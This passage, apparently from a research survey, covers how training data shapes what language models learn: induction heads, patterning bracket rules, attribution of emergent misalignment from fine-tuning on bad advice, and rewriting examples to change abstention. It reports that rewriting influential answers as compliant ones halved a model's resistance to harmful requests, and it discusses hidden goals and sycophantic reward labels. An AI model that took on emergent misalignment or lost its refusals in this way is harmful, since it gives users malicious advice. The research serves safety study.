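Similar changes appeared in Pythia-14M. Very early in training, learning opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa, but soon each hindered the other. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence began to help each other around step 128, and this influence strengthened for about 30,000 steps before it fell. For a closer look, the researchers trained a model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but a direct measure of those heads began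 to rise slightly earlier, so influence did not give advance warning of the transition.

They then tested whether the timing of an intervention matters. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps and quadrupled the loss on induction tokens during a single 500-step window. Across runs, the window began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000.

| Start of the window | Effect on the induction heads |
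|---|---|
| Earliest windows | Formed late or failed to form stably |
| Step 2,000 | Formed at about the usual time, and lasted longer |
| Steps 4,000 and 5,000 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The same upweighting can delay a mechanism or speed it up. The effect was worst when the influence between induction tokens was still relatively unfavourable, and best when it was rapidly becoming more helpful. All runs used the same starting weights and data order, so the exact times may not hold for other seeds.

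Lee, Smith and colleagues propose stagewise attribution, which traces a behaviour to particular data and to the period when those data had their effect. Methods that sum contributions over a whole run can hide this timing. An example that contributes +3 early and −3 later gets a total of zero, which may be correct for the finished model but hides two large effects.

The arithmetic models give mixed evidence for this approach. Worked examples were most common among the extreme scores before the model could solve any test problems, while isolated sums were most common as the skill emerged. But the rankings of individual blocks correlated at no more than 0.09 between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, so only the pattern across kinds of data was repeatable. The effects also did not peak as the skill emerged. Removing 1% of the data typically changed the loss slightly less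 at that point than before, and much less once the model had learned the skill.

### Thresholds in the data mix

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model's recall of facts can change abruptly as its training mix changes. They mixed invented biographies with web text, trained language models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture, and tested whether the models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Accuracy hardly changed up to 30%, so a linear prediction from there would miss almost the whole jump. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump is not just a product of marking answers right or wrong.

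Longer training did not remove the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million weights still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which is best used where it lowers the total loss most.

For example, suppose one unit of capacity can lower the loss on biographies by 2 or the loss on web text by 1. If biographies make up 30% of the data, using the unit on them lowers the total loss by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while using it on web text lowers the total by 0.7. At 40%, the figures are 0.8 and 0.6, so learning biographies becomes the better choice. A larger model has already learned more from the web text, so an extra unit used there reduces the web text loss by less, and learning biographies becomes the better choice at a lower share of the data.

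This explanation uses a limit on capacity where the free-energy formula uses a cost for complexity, but in both cases a small change in the data can alter which option is better. (Researchers have also used changes in the data to steer small networks between two rules for matching brackets.)

Gu and colleagues tested a remedy whose result is hard to reconcile with adding up the influences of individual training examples. They kept only a random subset of the biographies but left the total share of biographies in the training mix unchanged, so each remaining biography appeared more often. The models then memorised more biographies in total. If each biography has a small positive influence on the number memorised, summing those influences would predict that removing some biographies lowers that number.

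These experiments concerned facts and a simple calculation, so they don't show that harmful dispositions have similar thresholds. But they show why a single deletion that has no effect is weak evidence that the deleted kind of data is irrelevant. A better test is to retrain with the same change at several strengths. If doubling the change roughly doubles the effect, a linear prediction is probably safe within that range. The test should use a model of the intended size, because a data mix that teaches a small model nothing can be well above the threshold for a larger one.

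## Choosing data to change what a small model learns

A response matrix predicts how parts of a network would respond to a change in the data. Solving the same equation in reverse gives a change in the data that should produce a desired response. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) named this inverse step patterning and tried it on two kinds of small transformer. They retrained models on altered data to see whether the intended change appeared, which tests whether susceptibilities identify causes.

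### Solving for the data

Give the response matrix $\chi$ a row for each observable and a column for each token or kind of data. Let $h$ list the changes in the weights of the data and $\Delta\mu$ the resulting changes in the observables. Leaving out a constant factor, linear response predicts

$$\Delta\mu = \chi h$$

There are usually far more tokens than observables, so many different choices of $h$ give the same response. The natural choice is the smallest. Any part of $h$ that is perpendicular to every row of $\chi$ has no effect on the observables, so the smallest $h$ is a combination of the rows, $h = \chi^\top a$. Substituting this gives $\chi\chi^\top a = \Delta\mu$, and therefore

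$$h = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The matrix that multiplies $\Delta\mu$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. This formula requires the rows of $\chi$ to be linearly independent. If they aren't, some responses may be impossible to achieve, and a more general version of the pseudo-inverse gives the closest achievable one.

The invented example with two attention heads had these responses to word endings (first column) and repeated phrases (second column):

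$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 9 \\ 9 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both weights by 1 changes the two heads' observables by (20, 20). Raising the weight of word endings by 1 and lowering that of repeated phrases by 1 changes them by only (2, −2). The multipliers, 20 and 2, are the singular values of the matrix. Any matrix can be split this way into pairs of patterns, one in the data and one in the observables, and each pair has a singular value that measures how strongly the two are coupled. The pseudo-inverse splits the wanted response into the patterns in the observables and divides each part by its singular value.

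| Wanted change in heads A and B | Change in weight of word endings | Change in weight of repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| +1, −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1, 0 | +0.275 | −0.225 |

Separating the heads takes a change in the data ten times as large as moving them in the same direction, for a response of the same size. If the error of a linear prediction grows with the square of the change, the error will be about a hundred times as large. Data weights can also become negative, as Elliott and Murfet point out. To move the heads by +3 and −3, the weight of repeated phrases would have to fall from 1 to −0.5, and training would then push the model to predict them badly.

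Weak coupling also magnifies errors in the matrix. Suppose the sampler estimates the entries as 10.5 and 9.5 instead of 11 and 9. The small singular value is then 1 instead of 2, so the formula gives changes of +1 and −1, twice what is needed. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which replaces the factor $1/\sigma$ for each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, the changes are ±0.25 from the correct matrix and ±0.2 from the estimated one. The error matters much less, but the response is only about half as large as intended.

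In the language model that Wang and Murfet studied, the response shared by all heads accounted for 95.75% of the variance, and the component related to induction accounted for 2.24%. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so moving the induction component takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as moving the shared one by the same amount. Elliott and Murfet note that both experiments used the pseudo-inverse only to find the direction of the data change, and chose its size separately. The experiments therefore test whether the response is in the predicted direction, but not whether it has the predicted size.

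### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Baker and colleagues had already studied the language model, a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, and found a component that separates its induction heads from its other heads. When the target is a single pattern in the observables, the formula gives the paired pattern in the data. Wang and Murfet could therefore reweight each token according to its score on that component. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence had strongly negative scores. In one scientific abstract, the most negative scores were on rare biological terms, from their second appearance onward.

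They multiplied the loss on tokens with scores below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on tokens with scores above 0 unchanged, and interpolated the multiplier for scores in between. For each setting, they trained four models from different seeds for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where induction heads normally form. To detect these heads, they measured how much each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its previous occurrence.

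| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed sooner and matched repeats more strongly |
| 4 | Formed sooner and matched repeats more strongly; often three |

The lower-layer heads that supply information about the previous token followed a similar pattern. All three altered weights moved the circuit in the predicted direction, which is better evidence than a single deletion would be. But setting the weight to 0 also changed the responses to word endings and numbers, and every altered weighting gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the normal one in the runs that Wang and Murfet compared.

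It's less clear that anyone needs susceptibilities to get this result. Removing the reward for predicting repeats is an obvious way to suppress induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in models with 1 billion weights, using a simple rule that ignores the loss on a token if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the text. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the altered model.

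They also ran a control that Wang and Murfet did not, ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random. The choice of tokens mattered much more than their number. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the model with random masking and 13.3% for the model trained with the rule.

Scoring the data for the reweighting experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model, whereas checking for repeated pairs takes almost none. Susceptibilities might still find tokens that a plain rule misses. When Şahin and colleagues extended their rule to near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space, accuracy on random sequences ended 89% below the ordinary model's instead of 66% below. But the extended rule removed more than half of all tokens from the loss, so it is not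 very selective. A fair comparison would apply a plain rule and the susceptibility scores to the same network, with equal numbers of tokens.

Influence functions can also find data that affects induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used a head's contribution to copying as the observable and restricted the influence formula to that head's weights. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, deleting the most influential training samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random samples had no such effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and repeated nonsense.

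The altered models in that study eventually reached similar matching scores, so the chosen samples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. In another test, the heads kept developing even while the researchers ignored 95% of the samples. This is consistent with Wang and Murfet's result, because they suppressed induction tokens throughout training, while Chen, Luo and Pan removed only some of the useful samples, and for a limited period. If almost any text contains some repetition, the model can still learn the mechanism from the remaining samples.

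Suppressing a mechanism may also leave a related ability intact. Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, by how much the loss falls between the start of a passage and a later point. This measure rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Şahin and colleagues argue that the measure mostly reflects copying. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries, their altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. So a developer who uses data to weaken a mechanism still has to test the behaviour that the mechanism was supposed to produce.

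### Two rules for brackets

In their other experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two rules a model learns. The task, from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025), is to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. The Equal-Count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The Nested rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

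| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()(` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Testing only |

Every training string satisfies both Equal-Count and Nested or neither, so a model can fit the data perfectly with either rule. The unseen strings satisfy only Equal-Count. Accuracy on them is the share that a model rejects, so it is near 0 for a model that learned Equal-Count and near 1 for one that learned Nested. Li and colleagues trained 270 models, all of which scored at least 99% on ordinary validation strings, and found that most clustered around one rule or the other. Which rule a model learned depended on its depth, the weight decay and the random seed.

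When two solutions have the same training loss, the free-energy formula leaves only their learning coefficients to decide between them:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Nested})}{p(\text{Equal-Count})} \approx (\lambda_{EQ}-\lambda_N)\log n$$

The training set has 200,000 strings, so $\log n$ is about 12.2. Raising the learning coefficient of Equal-Count by 0.2, with nothing else changed, would multiply the odds of Nested by about 11. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise one coefficient relative to the other.

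The response matrix for this problem has two rows, $\chi^N$ and $\chi^{EQ}$, which describe how upweighting each training string affects the average excess loss near each solution. To favour Nested, the target lowers the first observable and raises the second by the same amount. If the two rows have the same length, the pseudo-inverse gives a change proportional to

$$\chi^{EQ} - \chi^N$$

Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap. Strings with a large positive gap make Equal-Count more complex relative to Nested, so adding them should favour Nested. If the two solutions respond to the data in nearly the same way, the gaps are small, so a large change to the data is needed.

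They estimated the gaps for 1,024 training strings, using the three models closest to each rule out of 30 that Li and colleagues had trained. They then looked for a recognisable type of string at each extreme:

- An almost-nested string is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Adding these strings should favour Equal-Count.
- An almost-equal string has two brackets too many of one kind, and its closing brackets are ahead of its opening ones at least as often as the reverse, as in `)())`. Adding these strings should favour Nested.

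They generated new strings of each type and built two datasets. For Almost Nested, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings with two copies each of 18,300 new ones. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 rejected strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. All the new strings break both rules, so neither dataset contains an example on which the rules disagree.

They trained 100 models on each dataset, from ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. They also measured the learning coefficients of 15 of the earlier models on all three datasets.

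| Dataset | Planned effect | Measured effect on learning coefficients | Mean accuracy on unseen strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Raise Nested's coefficient | Nested's rose; Equal-Count's hardly changed | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Raise Equal-Count's coefficient | Both fell, Nested's by much more | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained on the Almost Nested dataset learned Equal-Count, as planned. The Almost Equal dataset moved accuracy in the intended direction, but the learning coefficients did not change as predicted. The new strings made Nested simpler instead of making Equal-Count more complex. The difference between the coefficients still moved in favour of Nested, which fits the free-energy formula, so the theory of how solutions compete was more accurate here than the linear forecast.

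Wang and Murfet suggest that the forecast failed because the change was too large for a linear approximation. This is plausible, since the new strings made up more than a third of the Almost Equal dataset. But their procedure also departed from the formula in other ways. The most extreme strings at this end of the scale were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so they used the rejected strings, which were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. The generated strings matched that description but may not have had the same susceptibilities. Susceptibilities also predict changes in excess loss on the original data, whereas the measured coefficients used the loss on the altered data.

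The shift toward Nested may also have been weaker because the added strings were already relatively common. In a random sample of 100,000 strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and about 500 are almost nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that adding a rare type has a larger effect.

### How much the bracket test supports the method

The two altered datasets partly serve as controls for each other. Both replaced varied rejected strings with repeated copies of a narrower type, yet accuracy fell with one and rose with the other, so the loss of variety can't explain both results. The drop to 0.004 is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is less certain. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 0.07, even if the accuracies varied as widely as their means allow. But the runs share ten sets of starting weights, so the true uncertainty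 may be larger.

Wang and Murfet report no comparison with simpler ways of choosing the strings. One could rank training strings by how much higher their loss is in Equal-Count models than in Nested ones, which takes a single pass through each model. Someone who knows both rules might also guess the right strings. The string `)())` breaks the nesting rule at its first bracket, but its counts of opening and closing brackets differ by only two, so it should be easy to reject by nesting and harder by counting. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at the end. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can help find useful data, but not that they work better than these alternatives.

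Still, choosing between these rules resembles, on a small scale, choosing between two goals. A bracket model behaves the same under either rule throughout training, and the difference appears only in new situations, as with the agent that always found its coin in the same place. Wang and Murfet changed which rule the model learned without using the obvious remedy of adding correctly labelled strings on which the rules disagree. This is relevant to cases where developers cannot produce, or would not recognise, the situations in which a good goal and a bad one lead to different actions.

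The comparison depends on the two solutions having almost exactly the same training loss. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the posterior log-odds by 20, while a difference of 0.2 in the learning coefficient changes them by 2.4. Two goals in a large language model are unlikely to fit the training data this equally well, and even a slight advantage in loss could outweigh any change in complexity. The posterior is also only a rough guide to what gradient descent will find.

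The method also requires examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet already had models that followed each rule and a test to distinguish them. A developer worried about a hidden goal may have neither, and might not know which alternatives to compare. Even in the bracket task, Li and colleagues found a third group of models, with one layer and no weight decay, that classified the unseen strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would misclassify half of the rejected training strings, so these models must have handled the training data in some other way. When a data change is designed to shift probability between two known rules, the method doesn't predict its effect on a third rule that nobody has looked for.

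## Which fine-tuning examples make a model broadly misaligned

Researchers studying emergent misalignment know which dataset did the harm and want to find out what each example contributed, whereas in the bracket task they knew both rules and searched for data that would favour one of them. Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on other subjects. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that after fine-tuning on extreme-sports advice, 90% of a model's misaligned answers were not about sport.

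Broad misalignment from fine-tuning is a good test case for attribution. With only a few thousand examples, researchers can score every one, and retraining on an altered set takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Since the harmful answers often concern topics other than those in the fine-tuning examples, a method can't do well just by matching words.

### The bad-advice experiment in full

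Paulo and colleagues repeated their career-advice experiment with bad advice on cars and on education, keeping another 100 examples from each set for evaluation. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, for one pass through the data, or about 370 steps. Before training, OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers to the test questions more than 95% of the time. Ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families also became more misaligned when trained on the same data.

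The researchers scored each example's influence on the judged harm with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity of gradients. EK-FAC was slightly better, but the gap between the two was small. The main results for OLMo on career advice were:

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
| Random fifth removed | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth removed | About 40% |
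| Least influential fifth removed | Almost 55% |
| Random 5% only | Slightly higher than with all the data |
| Most influential 5% only | Up to 60% |
| Least influential 5% only | About 20% |

Examples with low scores can still cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on the least influential 5% raised the misalignment rate from under 5% to about 20%. But deleting random examples barely changes the rate, so the average influence must be close to zero, and some examples of bad advice must have negative influence. In the full dataset, these examples seem to keep the rate lower, perhaps by pulling the model toward milder bad advice.

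Training on 1% of the data had little effect, but those 59 examples provided only four training steps, and the learning rate was set to rise for the first ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples for as many steps as a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

The same results could occur if a few examples were very harmful, a few were mild and the thousands in between were all alike. To check, the researchers sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal groups and trained on each group alone. Training on the lowest group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points below that from a random tenth of the data, and training on the highest gave a rate about 20 points above it. The rate generally rose with influence, with some reversals, so the scores are also informative about the examples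 in the middle.

The order of the effects is therefore well supported, but their sizes don't fit a linear forecast. If each example added a fixed amount to the misalignment rate, training on a group alone should shift the rate by as much as deleting the group does, in the opposite direction, because random deletion changes nothing. Deleting the least influential fifth raised the rate by almost 10 points, so training on it alone should lower the rate by about 10. Training on just the lowest tenth lowered it by 20. Similarly, the deletion results imply that training on the top fifth alone should raise the rate by about 5 points, but training on just the top tenth raised it by 20. The shorter runs may account for some of this. Cosine similarity could not have forecast the sizes anyway, because it discards the length of the gradients.

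The scores partly measure how well an example teaches bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers about careers, from about 95% to slightly below 80%. Learning to give bad advice may be hard to separate from becoming broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

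The exact percentages also come from one judge and 44 questions. That number is normal for this field. Gupta and colleagues point out that many studies use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern with slightly different thresholds and with the average score, so the choice of threshold did not cause the 5-point drop.

### Scores from another model

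Attribution would take much less compute if a small model could find the influential examples for a large one. On the car advice, the example rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. On careers and education, some pairs had negative correlations. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so variation between seeds explains only a little of the disagreement between models.

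The results were somewhat better with retraining. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen or Llama models, removing the top-scoring fifth still usually had a different effect from removing the bottom fifth, but the difference was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a similar unevenness with insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with the gradients of harmful answers the misaligned models gave to ordinary questions. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, so an AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two.

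| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

In the last row, the secure program scored higher about three-quarters of the time, so a filter built on those scores would have removed mostly the wrong data. The signal was also weak or absent before the insecure-code training, so a developer screening the data in advance would have learned little from it. Reddy and colleagues did no retraining in this test, and they treat their scores only as a ranking.

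### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

Attribution takes a lot of computation, so it should beat a text classifier run on the examples. Paulo and colleagues compared attribution with WildGuard, an open classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled every bad-advice example unsafe, but its probabilities differed between examples, so they could be used to rank them.

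On the career data, removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the least harmful fifth raised it only to about 47%. WildGuard did better when the researchers trained on small selections, correctly separating more harmful groups from less harmful ones. In the test with ten groups, however, the misalignment rate mostly rose less steeply along WildGuard's ranking than along the influence ranking. The researchers note that nobody had calibrated WildGuard for this use and that a better classifier might work better.

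When half the data was good advice, the WildGuard classifier caught up with EK-FAC. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Training on the fifth of the data that either method ranked safest produced no misalignment. Deleting the fifth that EK-FAC ranked worst left a slightly less misaligned model than deleting WildGuard's worst fifth, even though about 4% of the examples EK-FAC picked were good advice. The bad examples EK-FAC picked seem to have contributed more to the misalignment than those WildGuard picked.

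EK-FAC performed poorly in a similar test in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. The paper mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used various methods to remove half of the mixture.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
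| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error, even before counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, which suggests it missed some of the most harmful ones. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite. The choice of observable may be one reason, since they contrasted better and worse answers to each question, and the result may depend heavily on such details. Kowal and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, although both use gradients and the Hessian.

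When a dataset mixes plainly good and plainly bad examples, a judge that reads the text is the better first choice. Attribution is easier to justify when all the examples look equally bad, as in the original career data.

### No known trait explains the influential examples

Some of the most influential career advice is absurd. One answer tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Another tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. The least influential answers include one that recommends a beginners' Scrum course to an engineer with 14 years' experience and one that recommends basic Excel lessons to a business analyst. Both are unhelpful but could pass for ordinary mistakes.

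Paulo and colleagues tested this impression by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The influential answers tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. Length and training loss predicted little or nothing. The researchers conclude that they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also leaves open why such broad generalisation occurs.

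Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, propose that broad misalignment comes from training a model to state things it does not believe. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Across all four subjects, the less probability the model gave to the wrong answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became.

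The worst mathematical answers were nonsense, so disbelief was not the only thing that changed. A second experiment controlled for this better by teaching the same 12 false facts in two ways. For one version, the researchers generated answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a description of a world in which the claim was true. They left both prompts out of the training data. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each version, the fine-tuned model was generally more misaligned when a probe showed that it still represented the true fact more strongly than the false one.

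This idea fits the absurd career advice, which a model would presumably disbelieve more than a poor course choice. However, disbelieved answers should also tend to have high training loss, and loss predicted influence poorly in the bad-advice data. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because loss also depends on wording. One could test the idea by measuring how strongly OLMo disbelieves each of the 5,900 answers, then retraining without the ones it disbelieves most.

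If the idea is right, content filters will miss some of the data that makes a model broadly misaligned. Llama Guard, another safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Activation directions for traits such as dishonesty responded to the false facts, but they gave similar scores to both versions, so they did not show which version would do more harm.

### Rewriting an example instead of reweighting it

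A developer who finds an influential example can also keep the question and change the answer. This is a different intervention from changing the example's weight. Deleting an example removes its loss from the average, while rewriting it also adds the loss on a new answer. If $I_{\text{old}}$ and $I_{\text{new}}$ are the influences of the two versions, linear response predicts

$$\Delta\phi_{\text{delete}} \approx -\frac{I_{\text{old}}}{n}, \qquad \Delta\phi_{\text{rewrite}} \approx \frac{I_{\text{new}} - I_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

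Suppose the old answer has an influence of −1 and the new one +6. Deletion raises the observable by $1/n$, and rewriting raises it by $7/n$. If the old influence is +1 instead, deletion lowers the observable by $1/n$, but rewriting still raises it by $5/n$. The original score doesn't measure $I_{\text{new}}$, so a ranking made for deletion may not be the best one for rewriting.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two interventions on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-probability of abstaining, and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with stock refusals or stock phrases of compliance. All runs for a given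 model used the same data order.

Deleting or doubling the selected examples had no consistent advantage over deleting or doubling random ones, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when the new answers were refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest influence rewritten | Lowest influence rewritten |
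|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Both ends of the ranking moved abstention in the same direction, as in the invented example. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, but deleting or upweighting more did not. Deletion may have failed because the predicted effect was smaller than the noise, since each group was only 2.5% of the data, while Paulo and colleagues deleted eight times that share.

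Luo and colleagues then tested whether influence methods detect the change from the original answers to refusals. For the classical formula, they replaced only the training example's gradient and kept the final checkpoint, its curvature and the abstention gradient fixed. The refusals scored higher than the original answers, and influences that had been negative became positive. For the Bayesian version, they evaluated both answers on the same draws from a local posterior at checkpoints throughout training. Loss on the abstention queries had a stronger positive correlation with loss on the refusals than with loss on the original answers. Both methods got the direction of the effect right, but neither test compared its predicted size with the result of retraining.

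The selected questions often asked for information a model could not have, and training a model to abstain on such questions is an obvious way to teach abstention. Selecting by influence still worked better than several simpler methods, including a probe for unanswerable questions, which often chose examples that already had suitable refusals. The comparison did not include using a language model to search the data for overconfident answers.

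The approach also worked on refusals of dangerous requests. Replacing the answers in the highest-influence examples with compliant phrases cut OLMo2-7B's score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 0.84 to 0.42. Doing the same to random examples cut the score to 0.63, while deleting the high-influence examples left it at 0.83. Replacing the high-influence answers with refusals raised the HarmBench score slightly, to 0.86, but halved the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model avoids refusing harmless questions.

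Luo and colleagues did not try this on emergent misalignment, where the natural test would be to replace influential bad advice with good advice. Rewriting can also fail when a behaviour doesn't depend on the rewritten part of the data. In the same project that tested financial advice, researchers removed all bold formatting from a model's fine-tuning data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

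## Behaviour learned from preferences and reinforcement

In the fine-tuning experiments, each example was a fixed text for the model to imitate. In preference training, the model learns from the difference between two answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it writes during the run. Both change what upweighting an example does. Reinforcement learning also breaks the assumption that upweighting one example leaves the rest of the data the same, because changing the model can change the answers it writes later.

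### What a preference pair teaches

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for open models, uses prompts that each have a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference, and computes a margin:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_w(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_w(y_r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

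Here $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, with $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\nabla\log p_w(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log p_w(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

This gradient replaces $\nabla\ell_i$ in the influence formula. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels, so a pair of equally flattering answers does little to teach the model flattery. A pair also loses influence as the model learns it, because the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ falls from 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference, to 0.12 at $m = 2$.

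Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used a simplified version of this score that ignores curvature. They ranked 5,000 pairs by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set, then trained two small models further on each third. The middle third worked best. Training on the best-matching third at first lowered the loss on held-out pairs but later raised it, which they attribute to overfitting. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

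A developer can swap the two answers in a pair instead of deleting it, which changes $m$ to $-m$ in the loss. According to linear response, swapping has $1/(1-\sigma(m))$ times the effect of deletion, a factor of 2 at $m = 0$ and 8.4 at $m = 2$. A pair that the model has already learned has a small gradient, so deleting it has little effect, but the swapped pair has a large gradient in the opposite direction.

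An older approach trains a separate reward model on the pairs and uses its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) could not apply attribution directly to the reinforcement stage, so it traced the reward model's scores instead. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well influence scores find biased labels. They flipped about 4% of 15,000 comparisons to favour sycophantic answers, trained a reward model, and measured each comparison's influence on the loss for a small set of unbiased ones. Influence identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.711, compared with about 0.6 for simpler statistical scores. They also measured influence in the original data, using a validation set that favoured concise answers. People judged 47 of the 100 most harmful comparisons mislabelled, compared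 with 13 of 100 random ones. The method finds bad labels, but these tests do not show what a language model would learn from the reward model's scores.

### A harmful behaviour that filtering reduced

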